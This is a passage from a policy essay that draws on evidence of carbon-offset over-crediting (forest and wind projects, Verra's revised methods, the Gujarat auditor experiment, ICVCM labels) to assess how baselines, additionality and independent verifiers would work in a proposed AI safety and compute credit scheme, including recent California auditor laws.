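|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found |
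| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction found |

The overall figure of about 16% could be too low, because Probst and colleagues counted the last two types as zero, though the studies could have missed a small real effect. It could also be too high, because most of the studies checked only some of the ways a project can earn too many credits. Because results vary by project type, a certifier that relied only on the overall figure would be far too harsh on HFC-23 projects and too generous to wind farms.

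The wind farms are a warning for AI because many earned credits they did not need, even though their output is easy to meter. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, studied more than 1,000 wind farms in India, some of which sold credits through the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme. They looked for farms that investors had built without credits in worse places than the credited farms, with less wind or further from the electricity grid. If investors built the worse farm without help, they would very likely have built the better one too. By this test, at least 52% of the approved credits went to farms that did not need them. The method catches only the blatant cases, so the true share may be higher, and Probst and colleagues left the result out of their average for that reason.

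### The dispute over forest credits

Forest baselines have been the most disputed. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, examined 27 projects in six countries. They compared forest loss at each site after the project began with loss in a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas that had been losing forest at the same pace beforehand. Only 6 of the 26 sites they could analyse showed evidence of reduced deforestation. The developers of the 18 projects with enough data had expected 89 million credits by 2020, of which West and colleagues judged 5.5 million (6.2%) to be real.

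All these projects held certificates from Verra, a non-profit standard-setter that has issued more than a billion credits. When the *Guardian* reported that forest projects were consistently issuing too many credits, Verra called the claim untrue because it relied on synthetic controls and similar methods. Verra also said in a technical review that different methods gave largely different results. This is a fair criticism of estimates for individual projects, since Probst and colleagues compared two sets of estimates for the same 26 projects and found a correlation of only 0.4 out of a possible 1. On average, though, 10.5% of credits were real by one set of estimates and 18.5% by the other, both far below what the projects claimed.

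*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) made more specific objections to the published version of West's study. Three of the four areas chosen to represent a Congolese rainforest were mostly savanna. The satellite data missed so much deforestation in parts of Africa that 89% of a project's benefit could go undetected. West and colleagues had also compared their estimates with the number of credits developers expected, rather than the smaller number they received. Correcting this and another calculation error raised the estimated share of credits that were real from 6.1% to 9.8%. One of the critics belonged to a Verra advisory group, but anyone can see the savanna in the satellite pictures.

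Later studies tested several of these objections. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 projects had reduced deforestation, but that the projects together claimed 10.7 times as much as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio was about 4. They also compared an independent satellite dataset with the developers' own maps, and the independent data showed more forest loss inside the projects than the developers' maps did. This only partly answers the satellite objection, because the dataset was not the one Mitchard and colleagues had criticised, and the developers had not reported forest loss in their comparison areas.

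Outside researchers might also have missed local threats, such as a planned farm, that made a project's forest more vulnerable than it looked. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the projects' claims. The 23 projects they examined claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the study estimated. Five of the claims were consistent with the study's estimates without any correction. A hidden factor as strong as travel time to the nearest town, the strongest known factor, would raise that number to 10. One three times as strong would still leave 6 claims unexplained.

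Several of these studies share authors, so they are less independent than their number suggests, but a separate team reached a similar conclusion. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 52 projects in 12 countries, and only 19% of the projects met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*. Over-crediting is therefore well established, although the exact ratio is not, and estimates for individual projects remain uncertain. An AI scheme would probably face the same difficulty, and it would need estimates for individual companies in order to issue them credits.

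The rules allowed much of the excess. Developers chose the "reference areas" that represented their own forests and could choose among several approved forecasting methods. Swinfield and colleagues examined 17 projects with mapped reference areas and found these areas easier to reach and less forested than the projects. The reference areas lost 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% in independently matched areas, although in so small a sample this difference could be due to chance. The forecasting models then raised the baselines further.

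### Did the revised rules help?

In November 2023, Verra replaced its main method for projects that reduce deforestation with VM0048. Under the new method, outside data providers map the risk of deforestation across a whole state or country and assign each project a share of the expected loss. Baselines last six years instead of ten. Developers no longer choose their own baselines, which removes a large source of bias.

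*VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, reports that as of April 2026 Verra had not yet issued the first credits under the new method but was about to. Calyx Global estimated that 15 established Brazilian projects would receive about 40% fewer credits on average. That is a real improvement, but probably not a complete one. Swinfield and colleagues found that the typical project had claimed about four times as much as it should have, and after a 40% cut it would still claim about two and a half times as much. This comparison is rough because the Brazilian projects may not be typical.

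Adverse selection also affected the change of rules. Projects that requested verification early enough could use the old method once more, and Calyx Global reports that a number did. Of four projects seeking verification in three Brazilian states, probably none would use the new maps. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines* reports that other developers complained that the draft maps were too conservative, and that Verra revised some of the maps. The complaints may have been justified, but developers had no reason to complain about maps that were too generous.

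The new baselines still assume that deforestation will continue at its historical average. Verra defends this as conservative in the long run, because regular updates will lower the baseline if deforestation falls. It also denies that developers favour low-risk sites, saying that they usually don't know the baseline when they start a project. Swinfield and colleagues reply that such forecasts have differed from actual deforestation by as much as 100%, and that governments may enrol just when they expect deforestation to fall. The researchers want standard-setters to issue credits only after comparing a project with similar unprotected forest over the same period.

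Correcting a baseline later works only if the developer is still in the scheme. Under its method, the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe had to compare its forecast with actual deforestation in the reference area and deduct any excess from its later credits. Verra eventually found that 15.2 million of the project's 26.8 million credits were excess. But the owner had withdrawn the project, so there were no later credits to reduce, and buyers had already retired 10.3 million of the excess ones. An AI developer could also collect excess credits for a few years and leave without making up for them, unless the scheme held back some of its credits or took a deposit.

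### Choosing a baseline for AI

The simplest baseline is the developer's own past record. If Alder had 10 incidents last year, its baseline this year is 10. This requires no data from rivals, but Alder can influence the number. It could postpone a repair until after the baseline year, or search hard for incidents that year and less hard afterwards. The method also favours companies with a bad record. A company that cuts its incidents from 20 to 15 earns five credits, while one that has always had 3 earns none. If the standard-setter resets the baseline to the latest result every year, Alder makes its own target harder whenever it improves, so it may hold back, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

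Growth in usage also complicates the comparison. If Alder's 10 incidents came from a billion requests and it handles two billion this year, a per-request baseline would allow 20. Alder could build its model into a spelling checker, add a billion harmless requests and earn 10 credits without preventing anything.

A baseline based on a company's past compute use also goes out of date quickly. If better training methods keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a developer that just keeps up with the industry will need 35% as much compute for the same result after a year. With a baseline of 100 million GPU-hours, it would earn credits for 65 million without extra effort. Ten years was too long to keep a forest baseline, and even one year may be too long for AI.

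An industry benchmark compares a developer with its rivals, so it can keep up with general progress. However, companies with naturally low-risk products may join and earn credits for no extra work. A translation service, for example, could easily beat an average based on chatbots. California's forest programme had this problem because it compared each forest with a regional average. Some owners earned credits simply because the natural mix of trees on their land already held more carbon than the average. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, recalculated the averages using more closely matching forests and estimated that 29.4% of the credits they examined, or 30 million tonnes, were excess.

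A benchmark based on the industry average can also become less strict if the whole industry gets worse. Suppose the average rises from 10 incidents to 14, and one company's count rises from 8 to 11. The company has become less safe, but its credits increase from two to three. With only a handful of leading developers, each one also noticeably affects the average, so the standard-setter should at least calculate each company's benchmark using only the other companies' counts.

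If the baseline were the legal minimum, credits would reward only what goes beyond the law, but AI laws often require a process without setting a number. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models test them for dangerous behaviour and reduce serious risks, yet it doesn't say how many tests are enough. A developer that ran 100,000 tests could claim that the law required only 10,000. Legal minimums also change slowly, so ordinary practice may soon exceed them. Developers that earn credits for exceeding the minimum would have a reason to oppose a stricter law.

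A fixed performance standard, such as five serious incidents per billion requests, applies to everyone. No company can shift it by changing its own records, so most of the gaming would happen when companies lobby for a lenient figure or choose which products to enter. The figure would soon become too lenient or too strict. If a good safeguard spread through the industry, everyone would earn credits for ordinary work, whereas a new method of attack could leave companies unable to meet the standard. The standard-setter could announce yearly reductions in advance, but it would have to guess the pace of progress.

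None of these options is as good as the matched comparisons that researchers now recommend for forests. Those comparisons need many similar places without a project, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and no two are alike. A certifier could not combine data from four of Alder's rivals into a convincing estimate of what Alder would have done without credits.

Alder could instead run an experiment, applying a new safeguard to a random half of its requests and comparing the two halves. Suppose the protected half had 3 incidents and the other had 7. If the safeguard did nothing, a split at least this favourable would still occur 17% of the time, so Alder would need more data. Attackers might also move to accounts without the safeguard, which would make it look more effective than it was. More importantly, the experiment would not show whether Alder would have introduced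 the safeguard anyway.

### Which safety work is additional?

Work that the law already requires should normally earn no credits. A scheme could make an exception where most companies ignore the law, on the grounds that the work would not otherwise happen. But it would then reward companies for obeying the law and give the government less reason to enforce it. If a new law requires work that has been earning credits, that work should stop earning them when the law takes effect.

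Publicly promised work is harder to judge. If Alder has promised to have outsiders test every new model, it presumably intended to do so without payment. But companies can revise voluntary promises, and Alder might have dropped this one when money ran short. Refusing credit for all promised work would encourage developers to promise less. A reasonable compromise would deny credit for work promised before the scheme was announced and require developers to register later projects before starting them. Registration would stop Alder from claiming credit for work it had already finished, but not for work it had already privately decided to do.

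Commercially useful work raises the same problem as the Indian wind farms. Suppose a monitoring system costs \$10 million and brings in \$12 million from customers who want a more reliable chatbot. Alder would build it anyway, so \$1 million from credits changes nothing. If customers would pay only \$9.5 million, the same \$1 million turns a loss into a profit, and the work is additional. The certifier has to rely on a sales forecast written by Alder to tell these cases apart. Alder could make an ordinary investment look additional by lowering the forecast from \$12 million to \$9.5 million.

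The certifier should doubt that a project depends on credits when they would pay for only a small part of it. Probst and colleagues report that wind farms earned little from credits compared with electricity sales, so the credits were unlikely to decide whether investors built them. A stricter scheme could accept only work with almost no commercial value to the developer, such as giving competitors a fix for a dangerous flaw. Protection against rare disasters might also qualify, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. But the results of such work are the hardest to measure, so a scheme that requires measurable results will tend to pay for fixing common failures, which developers already have a reason to fix because of their customers.

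### When a cap or a pass mark is safer

A cap is safer when the regulator cares about a total that it can measure, such as training compute. Experience with carbon also favors caps. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, finds that strong criticism dominates research on offsets, in sharp contrast to research on carbon pricing, which includes caps.

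The cap works only if the regulator doesn't let developers use baseline credits to comply with it. Calel and colleagues estimate that selling the Indian credits to regulated polluters substantially increased global emissions, because the polluters used them as permission to emit more. Suppose a regulator caps compute at 1,000 units but lets developers cover another 100 with efficiency credits. If only 16% of those credits represent real savings, as in the carbon projects, the industry exceeds the intended limit by 84 units.

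For dangerous failures, a non-tradable pass mark is safer than a credit. A model that should have failed may still pass the test, but that mistake doesn't allow another company to be less safe. The pass mark also removes the reason for low-risk firms to join, provided it applies to every developer, not just volunteers.

A baseline is easier to defend when an outside body sets it, every company has to take part, and the improvement is much larger than the likely error. Mistakes should also do little harm. A credit for using less electricity to answer the same questions might meet these conditions, but one for preventing a biological attack would not. Even when the conditions are met, a government or foundation could pay for the improvement directly and cancel the credit. If the baseline proved wrong, the funder would have wasted some money, but no other developer would have used the credit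 to excuse extra computing or weaker safeguards.

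## Choosing and paying the verifier

A sound baseline and an accurate meter are useless if the verifier signs whatever the developer sends it. Verifiers need income, and the companies they check have most of the money in the industry. A scheme must therefore settle who chooses the verifier, who pays it, what it may inspect, who can withdraw its approval, and who bears the loss when it makes a mistake.

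### What a favourable rating is worth

In the earlier example of a training run that needs 100 permits at \$1 million each, a developer saves \$40 million if its risk multiplier is 0.8 instead of 1.2. Suppose the assessment costs \$2 million and the verifier makes a \$400,000 profit. The developer's saving is then 100 times the verifier's profit. The developer could offer the verifier \$5 million of unrelated consulting work the following year and still keep most of the saving. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron when it overlooked signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

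A developer benefits from choosing its own verifier even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers would rate the same developer, whose correct multiplier is 1. Their errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the developer can find out all five ratings before hiring and choose the lowest, its multiplier will average about 0.88, saving it about \$12 million on the run. If a regulator picks one of the five at random, the average is 1.

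Even mild pressure on verifiers can matter. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even a non-profit like METR can face this pressure, because an evaluator that loses access to the leading models can no longer do its job.

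### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying verifiers comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

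The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In the control group, the old system continued. In the treatment group of 233 plants, they changed it in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
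- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and they reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher. Some of the same audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so lack of skill can't explain the false readings.

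In a survey at the end of the experiment, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for extreme violations. In 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

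The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have done little, since an auditor who expects no check can save money by inventing readings for whichever plant it is assigned. The higher fee may have mattered too. A scheme that copied only the cheapest of these changes might not get the same results.

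### Where the evidence stops short of AI

Random assignment works less well for AI than it did in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors who knew how to measure smoke. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and few outsiders can test those models well. If only five organisations are qualified and three have recently worked for the developer, the regulator is choosing between two. The developer could even remove a strict verifier from the draw by hiring it for other work first, which would create a conflict of interest. To prevent this, the regulator could bar verifiers from doing other work for any company they might later have to assess.

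Accurate AI verifiers are also harder to identify. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes one case in five. Inspectors who repeat 40 of its readings are almost certain to find at least one mistake, but if it does only four assessments a year, they have a 59% chance even if they repeat them all. A mistake they do find may be hard to prove, because two honest safety tests can disagree. Repeated meter readings should agree much more closely, so the Gujarat method would suit compute allowances better than safety credits.

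Many of the people with the right skills come from the companies they would be checking. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees may hold shares they can't yet sell, and that evaluators may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave even fewer verifiers, so a scheme might have to accept some of them, but require them to disclose their shares and not let them assess their former employer.

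Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. In a credit scheme, the penalty would be more automatic, since a less favourable report would mean fewer credits or a higher multiplier. But the automatic penalty would also give the developer more reason to influence the report.

### Private regulators and liability protection

Most proposals for overseeing AI companies through private verifiers have the verifiers do more than check a claim against someone else's rules. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to invent better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions,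 and the government would audit whether the regulators achieved the outcomes. Gillian Hadfield is a law professor, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy this oversight.

The proposal separates the political decision about how much risk is acceptable from the technical work of controlling it. This helps when governments lack expertise, but it complicates tradable credits. If one private regulator tests models with skilled human attackers and another uses a fixed list of prompts, their credits represent different things. Developers would prefer the easier test, and buyers would pay the same price for both credits unless someone compared the methods. A tradable unit needs a common standard, which would leave private regulators to compete on the cost and accuracy of their checks.

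Auditing private regulators by their outcomes also works best when harms are frequent. A government can tell within months whether a bank's private regulator has let fraud increase, but it can learn very little about an AI company's regulator from a year without a catastrophe.

Ball proposes voluntary certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Companies would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and several private bodies would compete to certify them, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. The certificate would cover the company as a whole, because developers change their models almost weekly and a rule tied to a particular model soon goes out of date. A safety credit has the same problem, since it may describe a version of the model that no longer exists when the buyer uses the credit. A company certificate would last longer but reveal less about the model that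 customers are using.

The legal protection is worth most to companies that expect many lawsuits. If certification costs \$5 million, a developer expecting \$50 million in claims has a strong reason to join, and one expecting \$1 million has none. This could usefully bring the riskiest companies under supervision. But their victims would give up claims because the company was certified, so a lenient certifier would make them more likely to suffer harm and less likely to receive compensation.

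The non-profit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, has turned his idea into model legislation. Under the *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state sets the goals and licenses "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). The IVOs write the technical criteria and certify companies that volunteer. A state may add legal protection as an incentive.

Fathom also wants states to recognise one another's standards, as they do with driving licences. A verifier could then seek approval in the least demanding state and work in every participating state. Recognition would be safer if each state could reject a particular verifier's certificates, though companies would lose some of the convenience of a single national system.

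### What the state laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Legislators rewrote both heavily, so descriptions of them vary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, covers a version that would have created a state commission for AI safety standards. Another version would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes neither the commission nor the protection from lawsuits.

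The enacted SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for designating an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO), and the procedures for suspending or ending that designation. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

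SB 813 lets the assessed company pay the verifier at reasonable market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report. Verifiers can still hope to be hired again, and that hope was probably enough to corrupt many of the auditors in Gujarat.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant position at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the enacted version lets them apply for one as soon as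 the audit ends.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, but does not require the auditor to publish it. The report must describe anything the auditor could not examine. A credit scheme would also need a rule giving buyers access to the report, because they can't judge a credit from a report that only the seller has seen.

Newsom then brought the preparations forward through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which requires the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the registry by 1 December 2027. The order leaves the 2029 ban on unregistered auditors unchanged. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives both 2027 dates for the registry, but the order sets the December one.

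Neither law creates credits or permits. A verifier that counted GPU-hours for a voluntary private scheme would probably not have to register, because AB 1405 covers only audits of controls needed to comply with state law. The laws could still give a credit scheme a list of verifiers and an authority that can punish them.

Connecticut's law includes a multi-year pilot. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. The department could know five verifiers well, but suspending one could remove a fifth of the market.

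On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations for California to require independent testing throughout the training, development and use of models. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Hadfield among the four outside experts who advised on them. Under the recommendations, the state would license verifiers and consider having officials assign their work instead of letting companies hire their own auditors. The legislature would have to enact these changes.

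In Hadfield and Clark's model, verifiers would compete for customers, which they could no longer do if officials assigned the work. They could instead compete on accuracy, with the state giving more assignments to those whose findings held up when others repeated the tests. This would work like the incentive pay in Gujarat, as long as enough tests were repeated to separate skill from luck.

### Should insurers do the checking?

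The AI Frontiers essay, from the Institute for Law & AI, objects that under most of these plans developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. A certifier could then please its customers by being too lenient. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money paying claims.

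Insurers may also have more reason to invest in safety than any single customer. In the Institute for Law & AI's example of fire insurance, a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, a benefit the homeowner has little reason to pay for. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house that does not burn. An insurer covering several AI developers could similarly fund research into a safeguard that all of them would use.

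One difficulty is that insurers don't yet know which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still didn't develop good ways to verify their customers' security. An AI insurer would therefore have to hire a verifier, though it would at least want the verifier's findings to be accurate.

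Insurers also undervalue safeguards against disasters larger than the policy. Suppose a disaster would cause \$100 billion of harm, the policy pays at most \$1 billion, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard is worth \$100 million a year to society but only \$1 million to the insurer. Liability insurance would not help detect an inflated baseline either. A developer that earned ten credits for two real improvements may have harmed nobody who could sue, so the insurer would have no claim to pay. Insurance could support a safety requirement, but it would not certify that an improvement was additional.

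Supporters of IVOs expect the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. Fathom wants the state to revoke the licence of any verifier that loses its independence from industry, and Hadfield and Clark want governments to audit private regulators as well as license them. The threat works only if the state finds out about lenient work. Gujarat's auditors also needed the regulator's approval, but they still routinely reported false readings until someone began to repeat their measurements.

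Supporters could also point out that American companies still pay the auditors who check their accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress made a committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect auditors' work. Shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false, can sue. Letting companies pay their own auditors can probably work under these conditions. But when a company buys a credit only to comply with a rule, there is no one like a shareholder who loses money if the credit is false and can sue.

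### Access and embedded evaluators

A verifier chosen by the state and paid from public money can still be useless if the developer controls what it sees. To check a compute claim, the verifier needs the job logs, the electricity readings and a complete list of data centres. To check a safety claim, it needs the version of the model customers will use, enough time to test it, and ideally a version with some safeguards switched off, so it can tell what the model would do if an attacker bypassed them.

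California's recommendations would give licensed verifiers sufficient access to the models and require them to send their findings to the state without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Because the findings would go directly to the state, a developer couldn't hide a bad report and hire another verifier. Developers will worry about leaks, especially of the model itself. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis, which would let a verifier examine a model without taking a copy.

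An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months instead of visiting for a test. In his order, Newsom asked the agency to examine whether large developers should have to host verifiers in their laboratories for periodic audits. If a developer updates its model every week, an annual inspection covers about one version in fifty. An embedded evaluator could learn about each change as it happened, hear what worried the engineers, and notice if the model sent for testing differed from the one customers received.

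The arrangement can also make an evaluator less independent. An evaluator who works alongside the staff every day may come to share their view of what is reasonable, and a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can restrict their access after an awkward report. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own employees at nuclear power plants as inspectors. It normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. AI evaluators would probably need to move more often, because there are fewer AI companies and evaluators get many more job offers, though each move would sacrifice some knowledge of the company's systems.

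The evaluator's contract should specify which systems it may examine, whom it reports to, and what happens if the developer refuses a request. Without those terms, an evaluator's presence in the laboratory is weak evidence of independent verification. For a credit scheme, the simplest rule would be to issue no credits for any period in which the developer withheld required access.

### Who pays for a mistake

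AB 1405's penalties for auditors who break its rules are removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General or another authority. Losing the right to do AI audits is a serious threat to a firm that depends on them, but a smaller one to a large accounting or consulting firm, which may earn little of its income from them. Licensed accountants also have a separate process, in which the state's accountancy board investigates complaints.

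It makes more sense to hold verifiers liable for faults they can control, such as skipping a required test, hiding a result or concealing a conflict of interest, than for all the harm their mistakes cause. Few verifiers could afford full liability. One that earned \$2 million from an assessment could not cover \$1 billion of damage. Full liability would also punish careful verifiers. A test with 95% confidence still passes some models it should have failed, and a verifier that had to pay for each of these would refuse the job or fail every model.

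If developers also have legal protection, victims bear the losses from honest mistakes. A state that grants this protection could require developers to contribute to a fund that pays victims when a certificate protects the developer.

### Four ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending \$19 billion to \$100 billion would contribute about \$10 million to \$50 million, which they compare to the average audit fees of the largest American companies. The \$40 million difference between two risk multipliers on a single training run would be close to the top of that range.

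An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period, so no single company could dismiss an assessor it disliked. But if three companies provided most of the money, they could threaten together to leave, so contributions would have to be compulsory for the fund to be secure.

| Who pays | Who normally chooses | What could bias the verifier | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
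| The developer | The developer | Hope of being hired again | Compute counts that a regulator can cheaply repeat |
| A pooled fund | The fund | Joint pressure from the largest contributors | Safety tests, if contributions are compulsory |
| The buyer | The buyer | A compliance buyer's wish for cheap credits | Voluntary purchases by buyers who care about quality |
| The state | The regulator | Political pressure, or a budget too small for proper tests | Minimum safety requirements |

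Buyers who care about quality may pay for an honest opinion, as some carbon credit buyers do with rating agencies. But if 20 buyers want the same developer's credits, each would prefer that another pay for the investigation. Buyers also see only the credits on sale, so they can't easily detect a data centre that the developer failed to report.

Having the state pay verifiers avoids these problems, but governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries. The industry can fund verifiers without choosing them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies do not select their inspectors. California's recommendations include a surcharge on AI companies' audit fees, but the revenue would fund a public computing service. While audits remain voluntary, such a surcharge would make companies slightly less likely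 to buy them.

For Christoph's permits, the regulator could instead add a small levy to each permit. If it sold 1,000 permits at \$1 million each, a 1% levy would raise \$10 million, enough for four assessments at \$2 million each and \$2 million of repeat tests. The levy should not depend on the multipliers that verifiers award, or verifiers would change their own budget by being lenient.

The regulator should spend most of the retesting budget on favourable ratings, because developers will challenge the harsh ones themselves. It should still retest some harsh ratings, because a verifier that expected checks only on its favourable ones could protect itself by rating everyone harshly.

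## Screening for quality with a premium label

Even an honest verifier will approve poor credits if the programme that issues them has lax rules. A premium label adds a second check by a separate body, which examines the rules and lets only some credits carry its mark. Carbon traders have had such a label since 2024, long enough to ask whether the labelled credits are better or only more expensive.

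### How the Core Carbon Principles work

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), a non-profit body, published ten "Core Carbon Principles" in 2023. ICVCM's *The Core Carbon Principles Impact Report 2025* (2025) lists four principles for crediting programmes such as Verra, which must have sound governance, track their credits in a registry, publish information about their projects and require independent verification. Another four require a project's emissions reductions to be additional, permanent, measurable and not double counted. The last two require safeguards for people and nature, and rule out projects that would lock in polluting technology.

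The Council applies the principles in two steps, which it calls "ticks". It first examines the programme's governance and safeguards, then each of the programme's methods, which are the rulebooks for particular types of project. A credit can carry the label only if both the programme and the method have passed.

Experts or a working group of interested parties assess a method, and the programme can respond to their draft report. A committee then recommends a decision to the Council's Governing Board, which has the final say. Afterwards, programmes report to the Council every year, and the Council carries out spot checks and investigates complaints.

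The programmes attach the label to their own credits, and the Council does not grade individual projects. If an approval comes with conditions, someone other than the Council has to check whether each project meets them.

The first tick is better understood as a way to reform programmes than as a way to choose between them. It excludes very little. Thirteen programmes have passed, and ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces CCP-Eligible program decisions* estimates that they account for more than 95% of all credits that voluntary programmes have issued. But programmes had to change their rules to qualify. Some changes were modest, such as the separate annual report that the American programme ACR promised, according to ICVCM's *Summary of Program Changes* (2026). BioCarbon, a programme with 54 projects, went further and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and on the risk of reversals.

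### Which methods passed

Most of the selection happens at the second tick. ICVCM's *Assessment Status* listed 45 approved methods in August 2026, while the Council announced 41 approvals and 25 refusals that summer. The table shows some of the decisions.

| Type of project | Decision | Main ground or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing gas leaks | Approved | For one crediting period only, as a stopgap until governments regulate leaks |
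| Capturing landfill gas | Several methods approved | For some, no electricity generation above 10 megawatts |
| Renewable electricity, older methods | Refused | Weak tests of additionality |
| Renewable electricity, Verra's revised method | Approved with conditions | Income from credits must make the project financially viable |
| Replacing SF6 in magnesium production | Refused | Additionality |
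| Protecting forests, new methods | Approved | No existing credits qualified at the time |
| Protecting forests that have lost few trees | Changes required | Evidence that past losses understate the future threat |

Refusing the older renewable-electricity methods had the largest effect. ICVCM's *Carbon credits from current renewable energy methodologies will not receive high-integrity CCP®* reports that they covered 236 million unused credits, 32% of the market at the time. ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions* explains that when the Council approved Verra's revision in 2026, it did not let any earlier credits use the label. The Council also withheld the label from 58.4 million credits for forests with little deforestation. Owners of these forests earn credits for a threat that does not appear in the forests' history, so the Council wants evidence that the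 threat is real.

S&P Global reported that in November 2024 the Council approved three methods for protecting forests but admitted that no existing credits from such projects were good enough. One of the three was Verra's VM0048, which doesn't let developers choose the baseline. Critics said this method should not have passed, according to Energy Connects' *Key Carbon Body Approves New Standards For Nature Offsets*.

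Counting approved methods exaggerates how many credits qualify. Verra's programme has issued about 6.44 million credits under the approved versions of a method for capturing methane from coal mines, but the Council expects few of them to meet its conditions. S&P Global reported in October 2025 that the Council's chief executive, Amy Merrill, also blamed the low supply on large programmes that held back older methods while moving projects to new ones.

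Supply has grown since then. Approved methods covered 27 million unused credits in August 2024 and 51 million in November 2025. The total reached 115 million by July 2026, but that figure includes credits that buyers had already retired. Merrill said that month that labelled credits made up at least 13% of new issuance (Carbon Pulse, *CCP label now applies to at least 13% of fresh carbon credit*, 2026). Programmes that issue nearly all credits have passed the first tick, but most new credits still lack the label.

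### A respected programme can have weak methods

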